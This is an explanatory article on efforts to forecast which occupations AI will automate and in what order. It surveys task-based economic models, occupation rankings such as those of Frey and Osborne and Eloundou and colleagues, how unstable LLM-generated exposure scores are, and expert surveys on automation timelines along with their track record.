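# Forecasting which jobs AI will automate, and in what order

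## The 2015 question and the economics of automated tasks

Forecasting job automation means predicting which kinds of work machines will take over, how soon and in what order, and how that will affect employment and pay. The fear that machines will take people's jobs is much older than computers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars, and in 1930 John Maynard Keynes called the problem "technological unemployment". In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission on automation, which concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", as the MIT labor economist David Autor quotes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015).

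Three researchers concerned with AI safety took up the subject in the same year: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Their paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016; printed in AI Magazine in 2015), accompanied an open letter signed by more than 8,000 people. It lists "labor market forecasting" first among its short-term priorities. Under that heading, they ask, "When and in what order should we expect various jobs to become automated?" They then ask what automation will do to the pay of three groups: people with fewer skills, people in creative work and information workers of various kinds.

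The three cite only one work on the order in which jobs might be automated, a 2013 ranking of occupations by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They thank Osborne and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson for feedback. They also worry that AI might push incomes further toward a power law, in which a few people receive a very large share of the total, even if it greatly increases humanity's total wealth. They add that the resulting gap could fall disproportionately along lines of race, class and gender.

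The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit of which Tegmark was president, circulated a longer companion list for potential grant applicants. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* divides the forecasting question into narrower ones that researchers could study. Some concern how fast past automation displaced workers, in which industries and places, how long those workers took to find new jobs, and whether anything about AI gives reason to expect a different pattern. Others concern what makes an industry easy or hard to automate, and which jobs could be automated after one particular advance. The last is whether anyone can foresee at all that machines will take over most of an industry, and if so, whether they can do it 20 years, 10 years or only six months ahead. Economists still disagree about this. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate whose work Russell and colleagues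 cite for the power-law worry, spoke of "a high level of uncertainty" about the size and timing of AI's effects in a July 2026 statement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

Funding followed, but little of it went to forecasting which jobs AI would automate. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. One was Michael Webb, a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, for whom the institute recommended $76,318. Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* (2023) describes his project, which took automation as given and set out to find the best path of taxes and subsidies. A more automated economy may need more redistribution, but higher taxes discourage the human effort on which further progress depends. AI Impacts, a small research group, received $49,310 for a year of work, as Grace (2015) reported in *New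 funding for AI Impacts*. It proposed to compare the computing power of brains and supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. That work is relevant to when machines might do nearly everything, but hardly to which jobs they would do first. Both recipients later came closer to the 2015 question, Webb with a measure of occupations drawn from patents and AI Impacts with surveys of AI researchers.

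### Tasks and jobs

Most economists who study automation start by dividing work into tasks. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability to perform tasks. Drafting a letter and lifting a box are both tasks. An occupation, the category that official statistics count, is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine does a task a worker used to do, while augmentation means that a machine helps a worker who still does the task.

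Radiology shows that machines can take over parts of an occupation while demand for its members grows. Radiologists detect abnormalities on scans, but they also check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate results and sign reports. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products with clearance from US regulators, according to Chicago Booth Review, yet hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. An aging population explains part of the shortage, so the case doesn't prove that AI creates jobs for radiologists.

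*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) turned this way of thinking into a model. In the model, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them in code. A bookkeeper's arithmetic is routine, for example, while driving through city traffic is nonroutine. The distinction has little to do with how dull or easy people find a task. Combining it with the distinction between mental and manual work gives four predictions.

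| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

The mathematics is short. Let output be

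Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks. Because L_R and C simply add up, a computer is a perfect substitute for a routine worker, and the routine wage can be no higher than the price of the computing that does the same work. When that price falls, the wage falls with it. Firms buy much more computing, each nonroutine worker has more routine input to work with, and nonroutine pay goes up. With β at one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine one. Workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work switch to the nonroutine kind.

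To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined US employment data for 1960 to 1998 with the Labor Department's Dictionary of Occupational Titles. (Its successor is O*NET, the database of tasks, skills and abilities that most later rankings of occupations use.) From 1970 on, work shifted away from both kinds of routine task and toward nonroutine mental tasks, most strongly in the industries that computerized fastest.

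One of their checks was in effect a forecast made with hindsight. They measured how routine the work of 140 industries was in 1960, before computers mattered much, and tested whether this predicted computer use in 1997. An industry whose work was 10 percentage points more routine in 1960 stood about 19 points higher in the 1997 ranking by computer use. But the 1960 measure accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries. Some of the remaining variation is due to the crudeness of the measures. Even so, a good theory applied to a known technology predicted the direction correctly but didn't explain most of the order.

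The model accounts for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this contribution came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same. Secretaries, for example, did different work in 1998 than in 1970. Forecasts based on a fixed list of tasks miss such changes.

### What happens to the rest of the job

Autor thinks commentators overstate how much machines replace workers, because they overlook how automation affects the tasks people still do. He borrows the O-ring model, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a failure at any step of production ruins the product, improving one step is worth little if the others often fail. Once machines make the other steps reliable, the step still done by people becomes more valuable.

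Autor's main example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew modestly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more. Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but the number of urban branches grew by more than 40 percent, which roughly offset the loss. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards. Deregulation also encouraged banks to expand, so cash machines explain only part of the growth in branches, and Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

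Autor also explains why some tasks were hard to automate for so long. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we know more than we can tell." People can recognize a chair or break an egg into a bowl without being able to state the rules they follow, and a programmer cannot code rules that nobody can state. Autor sees two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings enough for an inflexible machine to work in them, as Amazon did in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves to human pickers. They can also use machine learning, in which software infers the unstated rules from many examples.

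In 2015 some researchers expected machine learning to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew, while others thought it would miss the important exceptions. Autor doubted that machines would soon handle the vast majority of tasks, and he cited Frey and Osborne for the opposite view. The technology has since developed more as the first group expected. AI models now write persuasive paragraphs and develop hypotheses, both of which Autor had given as examples of tacit tasks. His economic argument does not depend on exactly which tasks machines can do, but it does require that there be some they can't.

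### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University have studied whether labor as a whole gains or loses. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) models an economy in which technology both lets machines take over existing tasks and creates new ones that people do better. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) applies the framework to US data.

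Three forces act on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers it when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises it, because automation lowers costs, output grows, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. The reinstatement effect raises it too, as new tasks appear. New job titles in the census give an idea of these tasks. Those from the 1980s and 1990s, which Autor cites from work by Jeffrey Lin, are mostly for jobs that use new technology, such as web developer, and new personal services, such as personal chef.

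A small calculation shows how the first two forces offset each other. An industry's wage bill equals the value it adds multiplied by labor's share of that value. If automation cuts labor's share from 60 to 57 percent, the wage bill grows only if value added rises by more than about 5.3 percent (60 divided by 57 is 1.053). Workers do badly when a machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, because it takes over their tasks but adds almost nothing to output, so a much more productive machine can be better for them.

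Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, is harder to forecast than displacement because a list of today's tasks includes the ones machines might take over but not the ones that do not exist yet.

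The theory allows automation to raise or lower employment, so its effect has to be measured. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measured the effect of industrial robots by comparing US commuting zones, which are areas within which people both live and work. It calculated each zone's exposure to robots from the advance of robotics in each industry and the share of local workers in that industry. A zone with many car workers therefore counted as heavily exposed if robotics advanced in car making generally, regardless of how many robots its own factories bought. This helps to separate the effect of robots from local problems that might have led firms to automate. The most exposed zones had also shown no unusual trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

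According to *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowered the ratio of employment to population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives the period as 1990 to 2007 and converts the employment result to about 3.3 workers replaced per robot nationally. The two estimates are consistent. If six in ten people have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to about 1,670 people, and 0.2 percent of 1,670 is about 3.3. The 2017 working paper version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo) gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

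So displacement can outweigh the effects that create work, as it did for this technology in this period. It is unclear how much of this result applies to AI, because the balance depends on how much a technology saves and which new tasks come with it. The study also compares places, so it doesn't show the order in which occupations lose work.

### How demand decides the number of jobs

Within a single industry, automation's effect on employment depends heavily on how much more customers buy when the price drops. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, here called e. When the price falls by 1 percent, the quantity sold rises by about e percent.

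Suppose output per worker doubles, labor is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The price halves. If the elasticity of demand, e, is constant, customers buy 2^e times as much as before. Each worker now produces twice as much, so the industry needs 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1), times as many workers. With the same machine doing the same share of the work, employment falls to 0.71 of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises to 1.41 times its old level at 1.5.

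The good outcome is more fragile than this example suggests, because it depends on labor's share of costs. If labor is only half of costs and everything else stays the same, doubling output per worker cuts the price by just a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much, which leaves the industry with 77% of its old workforce. Employment would hold steady only at an elasticity of about 2.4.

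Some industries have shrunk in relative size as their technology improved, and others have grown. Farm productivity rose enormously, but households did not want correspondingly more food, and agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Health care has taken a growing share of income as its technology improved. Autor points out that rising incomes affect demand, as do prices, and people spend the money they save on one product on others. Cars destroyed the livelihoods of stable hands and blacksmiths, while roadside motels and fast food grew up to serve drivers, which helped total employment but did little for the displaced workers.

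### Why pay can move the other way

Employment and pay need not move together. In the United States, low-paid service work grew quickly after 2000 while its wages fell. Autor's explanation, which he calls a strong hunch, is that people who had lost middle-skill routine jobs, or could no longer find them, crowded into this work, which needs little training. Professionals had more protection from new competitors because their jobs require years of study.

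In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson distinguish expert from inexpert tasks, which the older division between routine and nonroutine tasks does not do. They argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which kind it removes from an occupation. If it removes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify, so pay tends to rise even as employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay tends to fall and employment can grow. They find both patterns in four decades of US data.

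Automating a task can put upward or downward pressure on pay, depending on whether the task was the inexpert or the expert part of the job. Counting notes was the inexpert part of a bank teller's work, and a teller who could also sell loans was worth more once machines did the counting. Knowing the streets was the expert part of a taxi driver's work. Navigation software takes that over and leaves the driving, which most adults can do, so it puts downward pressure on pay. The 2015 question about less skilled, creative and information workers therefore has no single answer for any of these groups, because each includes jobs of both kinds.

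Automation also depends on whether anyone installs the machine. Webb discussed this a few months before his grant, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Michael Webb, April 3, 2015* (2015). He said that Britain had lost more than half its retail cashier jobs between 2007 and 2014, mainly because of self-checkout machines, and that cashiers were easy to replace because they had no union to resist and changed jobs often. Software could in principle also take over many of a doctor's functions, especially diagnosis, but he thought medical institutions might refuse to allow it in order to protect doctors' jobs. He added that people had often been wrong in predicting what machines would not do, such as play chess or drive cars.

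Cashiers and diagnosticians could thus rank next to each other on technical feasibility and still have quite different outcomes. Forecasting jobs from such a ranking also requires knowing what the machine costs, who can block it, how much more customers will buy and what new work will appear. To forecast pay, one must also know which part of the job the machine takes over.

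## Ranking occupations by what machines can do

The ranking that Russell and colleagues cited is still the best known. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers or computer-controlled machines could take over each of 702 US occupations. They kept the production function of Autor, Levy and Murnane but drew the line between the two kinds of labor in a different place. Because of machine learning, they expected machines to take over many nonroutine tasks too, including truck driving and legal writing. What would hold machines back, in their view, was three "engineering bottlenecks":

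- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home
- creative intelligence, the ability to come up with ideas that are both new and valuable
- social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care

### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's tasks in O*NET and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought existing equipment could do all of them, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

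They then picked nine O*NET variables to stand for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. For most of these, O*NET rates the level a job requires. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and performing open-heart surgery is high.

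Frey and Osborne extended their estimates from 70 occupations to 702 with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples. It treats each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings. A point surrounded by occupations labelled 1 gets a high score f, and one surrounded by occupations labelled 0 gets a low score. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. A point far from every labelled example gets a probability near 0.5. The method can also learn that the effect of one rating depends on another, for example if originality matters only in jobs that need little dexterity.

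To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, using 100 random splits. Its average AUC was 0.894, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled automatable scores higher than a randomly chosen one labelled not automatable.

That AUC measures how well the nine ratings reproduce the labelers' opinions, because the same people labeled the occupations in both the training half and the test half. It doesn't measure how well the classifier forecasts automation. If the labelers were wrong about what machines could do, the classifier would have learned their mistake. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can tell whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it.

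"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) classifies 47 percent of US employment as at high risk of automation (a probability above 0.7), 19 percent as at medium risk (0.3 to 0.7) and 33 percent as at low risk (below 0.3).

### Two waves and a plateau

Frey and Osborne also suggest treating their probability scale as "a rough timeline", with the high-risk occupations automated first, perhaps within a decade or two. This first wave includes most workers in transportation and logistics, most office and administrative support workers, production workers, and many people in sales and services, such as cashiers and telemarketers. A "technological plateau" follows, during which machines gradually get better at perception and manipulation and take over work such as installation and repair. The second wave depends on machines gaining creative and social intelligence, and it reaches low-risk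 occupations such as managers, teachers, health professionals, artists, engineers and scientists. Lawyers are also in the low-risk group, although paralegals are in the high-risk one.

The evidence is stronger for the last wave than for the plateau. Average originality is 51 in the low-risk group and 32 in the high-risk group, as expected. But average manual dexterity is 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group, so the jobs expected to be automated first need slightly more dexterity than those expected to be automated later. Of the three dexterity and workspace ratings, only cramped work space is higher in the medium-risk group than in the high-risk group.

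A more basic problem with reading probabilities as dates is that a probability of 0.95 means the classifier is very confident that an occupation is automatable, not that it will be automated soon. Someone could be nearly certain that machines will eventually do a job and still expect automation to take 30 years.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is the share of jobs existing in 2010 that machines could become technically able to do over an unspecified number of years. It leaves out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new work that automation creates. Frey and Osborne say they do not try to estimate how many jobs machines will actually take over.

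### Why another study found 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, found a much smaller share of jobs to be automatable. The average across 21 countries was 9 percent, with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria.

Most of the gap comes from the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues used the tasks that workers perform at their individual jobs, according to the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016). Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers and their occupation has a probability of 0.9. The occupation-based method puts all 100 at high risk. If 80 of them also advise clients or train colleagues, and this brings their probabilities below the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, the job-based method counts only 20. The cut-off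 exaggerates the difference, since a job that moves from 0.75 to 0.65 drops out of the high-risk group.

Arntz and colleagues argue that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne tried to guard against this by counting an occupation as automatable only if machines could do all its tasks. But they could apply that rule directly only to the 70 occupations they labelled, and they estimated the probabilities for the other 632 from nine general ratings.

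Although their estimates are far apart, the two studies largely agree on who is at risk, and both find a higher risk for less educated workers. A job outside the 9 percent can still change a great deal, because machines may take over a large part of it.

### Looking for AI in patents

Frey and Osborne's labels came from expert opinion. Michael Webb, one of the 2015 grant recipients, looked for evidence in patents. His 2019 paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measures how much the text of a technology's patents overlaps with the text of job tasks. For AI, he drew 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. If "diagnose disease" were a common pair in those patents, for example, occupations whose tasks include diagnosing diseases would score high.

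Webb found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. He also tested his method on past technologies, and reports that occupations with high scores for software and industrial robots went on to lose employment and wages. This is a better test than Frey and Osborne's AUC, because the outcomes did not depend on the researcher's own labels. Webb used the size of the earlier losses to predict AI's effects, which assumes that AI will affect jobs as software and robots did. Patents filed before 2019 also contain little about the chatbots that came later.

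### Exposure to language models

Most of the recent work uses a measure designed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023, revised 2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET for "exposure" to these models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

A task is exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it. The quality must stay the same, in the sense that whoever receives the work would not notice or care about the AI's help. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

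- **E0:** no exposure, because AI would save too little time or lower the quality.
- **E1:** direct exposure, because a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **E2:** indirect exposure, because a chatbot alone could not halve the time but additional software built on the model could. Tasks that need image capabilities also count here.

From these labels, the paper computes three scores for each occupation:

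α = share of E1 tasks

β = share of E1 tasks + ½ × share of E2 tasks

ζ = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks

If three of an occupation's ten equally weighted tasks are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, its α is 0.3, its β is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and its ζ is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The occupation is 30, 50 or 70 percent exposed, depending on how much weight one gives to tasks that need software that may not exist yet. The scores also depend on the 50 percent threshold, which Eloundou and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. A task that AI makes 45 percent faster counts the same as one it cannot help with at all.

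The headline results use β. About 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. By the human ratings, the second share would be about 3 percent if only E1 tasks counted and 49 percent if E2 tasks also counted in full.

### Better-paid work becomes the more exposed

Frey and Osborne illustrated their theory by comparing dishwashers with public relations specialists. They considered dishwashing easier to automate because it requires little social intelligence. Ten years later, human raters gave public relations specialists a β of about 81 percent. Occupations that need at most three months of preparation, including dishwashing, averaged 6 percent.

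The same reversal appears across the whole labor market. In Frey and Osborne's ranking, the probability of automation falls steeply as pay and education rise, while in Eloundou and colleagues' ranking, exposure tends to rise with pay. None of the workers in jobs that require the least preparation are in occupations with a β above one half. The share is 34.5 percent for jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree and 26 percent for jobs that require more preparation than that. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six sets of projections and found that those published since 2020 link higher exposure to higher salaries.

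The reversal happened partly because the technology changed. Language models turned out to be good at writing and programming, skills that Eloundou and colleagues find strongly associated with exposure. But the two rankings also measure different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, could do an entire job. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether language software could speed up a job's tasks. A dishwashing robot would count only in the first ranking, so the reversal doesn't show that dishwashers' jobs have become safe.

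### The same job gets different scores

Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, label tasks. Under ζ, the humans rated 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 rated 86. The researchers warn that GPT-4's answers change with the wording and order of the prompt, and that the human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

Newer models disagree much more. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across the models, and agreement on labels was as low as 57 percent. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The choice of model also affects the results of research that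 uses the scores. In county-level data, the estimated effect of AI ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive.

The models in this experiment disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). These jobs are the hardest to divide into tasks, and they depend heavily on judgment and relationships, which a list of tasks tends to miss.

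*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used eight models to score how exposed tasks are to AI. The models agreed substantially on which tasks were more exposed than others, but only moderately on how exposed they were. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasting the order of automation, which depends more on the ranking than on the overall level. Older models gave scores about 0.1 lower on average, so part of the difference in level reflects progress in AI.

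But the order also depends on how one counts E2 tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models rate every task again and adjusted the results to match records of how people use Claude. They then varied the weight (one half in β) on tasks that need extra software or image capabilities. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

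| Weight on these tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

At a weight of one half, the two sets of scores rank occupations very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). At a weight of zero, the correlation falls to 0.54. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much unrealized potential should count today. Even at the usual weight, some scores change a lot. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

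Measures built on different methods agree even less. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports that its scores correlate at 0.29 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and at 0.14 with Webb's AI scores. Agreement is much better when the comparison is narrower. For example, the part of the Atlas measure that concerns physical work correlates at 0.72 with Webb's robot scores. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using "exposure" for several different things.

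### Evidence, averages and learnability

One proposed remedy is to make models consult evidence before they rate a task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, supplied models with news reports, research abstracts and O*NET data on working conditions. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, altered more than 20 percent of labels without this material and less than 1.6 percent with it. When the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label more than 72 percent of the time.

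Stable answers can still be wrong, especially if the news reports exaggerate what AI can do. The group's work with seven models is another reason for caution, because the added material mostly changed the level of exposure, while combining several models improved the ranking of tasks.

Others combine whole measures. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and co-authors combined five exposure frameworks to explain about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, substantially more than any single score did. Steele and Cruz average five projections to advise people on careers, and find that healthcare practice offers the best balance of high pay and low exposure. Averaging helps when the errors in different measures are independent, but is less useful when the measures miss the same things or when one concerns robots and another concerns chatbots.

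Rankings can use records of what people do with AI instead of a model's opinion, but those records depend on who the users are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that changing only the platform the records came from altered an estimate of employment change after ChatGPT by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business products gave estimates with opposite signs.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closer to forecasting the order of automation because it assesses what AI could learn next. Its index scores how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system attempts a task repeatedly and gets a reward when it does well. This training works best when a computer can easily simulate the setting and check the result. An AI model first gives a score of zero to tasks that need a physical body, which make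 up 44 percent of the total. It then rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the output and how often feedback arrives. If S is the average rating, the task's score is (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100, so an average of 7 gives about 67.

Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks rank highest. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high here but low on general AI exposure, because a computer can check the outcomes of their work but the work involves little text. Musicians and chief executives score low here but high on general exposure. The link with pay is weaker than in Eloundou and colleagues' ranking. The score rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth.

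Three models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. This agreement makes the index more reliable than most, but all three models could be wrong about what is learnable. A better test of the index is whether AI improves fastest at the tasks with the highest scores.

### From exposure to jobs

Even a perfect exposure score would not show whether anyone uses the technology. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated workers using a chatbot for their tasks and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of US occupations. But recorded use of Claude was low for 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings. The main obstacles to further savings, besides the limits of chatbots, were privacy and companies' proprietary systems.

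Cost also affects whether employers adopt a machine. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that eighteenth-century cotton producers at first mechanized only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of capital than elsewhere. Producers in other countries had access to the same machine, but using it was not profitable. Laws can also hold back a technology that works. Frey and Osborne note that US states would have to change their rules before driverless cars could spread.

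Finally, Eloundou and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that fill 20 hours of a 40-hour week, so the same work takes 30 hours. An employer could cut a quarter of its staff and produce as much as before, or keep everyone and produce a third more. The exposure score is the same in both cases, and the choice depends largely on whether customers will buy the extra output.

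## Forecasts with dates and their record

Of these rankings, only Frey and Osborne's included even a rough date, "a decade or two." Researchers who wanted dates have mostly asked the people who build AI.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, one of the 2015 grant recipients, has run the best-known surveys with academic colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do a given kind of work. Others gave the chance that machines could do it within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

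| Work that machines could do as well as people or better | Year with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|
| Translating languages (compared with an amateur) | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Retail sales | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Surgery | 2053 |
| Mathematical research | 2059 |
| All tasks | 2061 |
| All occupations | 2138 |

Respondents disagreed much more about dates than about order. Those who had studied in North America expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years, while those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30. But both groups expected truck driving and retail to be automated first, surgery a few decades later, and their own job, AI research, last. Those who had studied in North America expected automating AI research to take about 124 years, three times as long as surgery.

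*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The forecast date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, but even so, dates that shift by 13 and 48 years in one year are too imprecise to plan a career around.

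The respondents still thought their own kind of work was hard to automate. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in the official category "Computer and Mathematical". They expected it to be 17 years before machines could wire a new house, 22 before they could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 before they could solve a famous open problem.

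All these dates are forecasts of when automation will be feasible. For individual tasks, the 2023 respondents estimated when one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to. So a date of 2027 for truck driving is not a forecast that truck drivers will be out of work that year.

### Two questions, 70 years apart

In all three rounds, the answers for "all tasks" and "all occupations" have differed by more than 60 years, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so few respondents had a chance to notice the conflict.

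Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several. Respondents asked about all occupations first had to consider four specific ones (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) and name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem further off. The word "occupation" may also have brought physical work to mind more readily than "task" did. Or respondents may have answered a question about adoption, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this same mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

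A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability put the date with a 50% chance for all tasks 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the researchers average the two.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) put an almost identical question about all tasks to roboticists and a broader group of AI experts. The roboticists' median date was 2065 and the AI experts' was 2061, both close to the 2016 survey's. This agreement doesn't show that the dates are right, because people who share a field and its assumptions can easily be wrong together.

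### Checking the old predictions

About six years after the first survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with events and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". They were less accurate about the order. They had expected a machine to win at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, and to write a good school essay only in 2026. Machines could write the essays in 2022, but still couldn't do the other two when Asterisk checked. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but they matter when predicting whether laundry workers or copywriters will be automated first.

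Frey and Osborne's ranking is harder to check, because they forecast what machines could do, while official statistics measure employment. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez of the OECD followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using risk scores from an OECD adaptation of Frey and Osborne's method. Employment grew by 6 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in the low-risk ones, so the scores did identify the group of occupations that grew more slowly.

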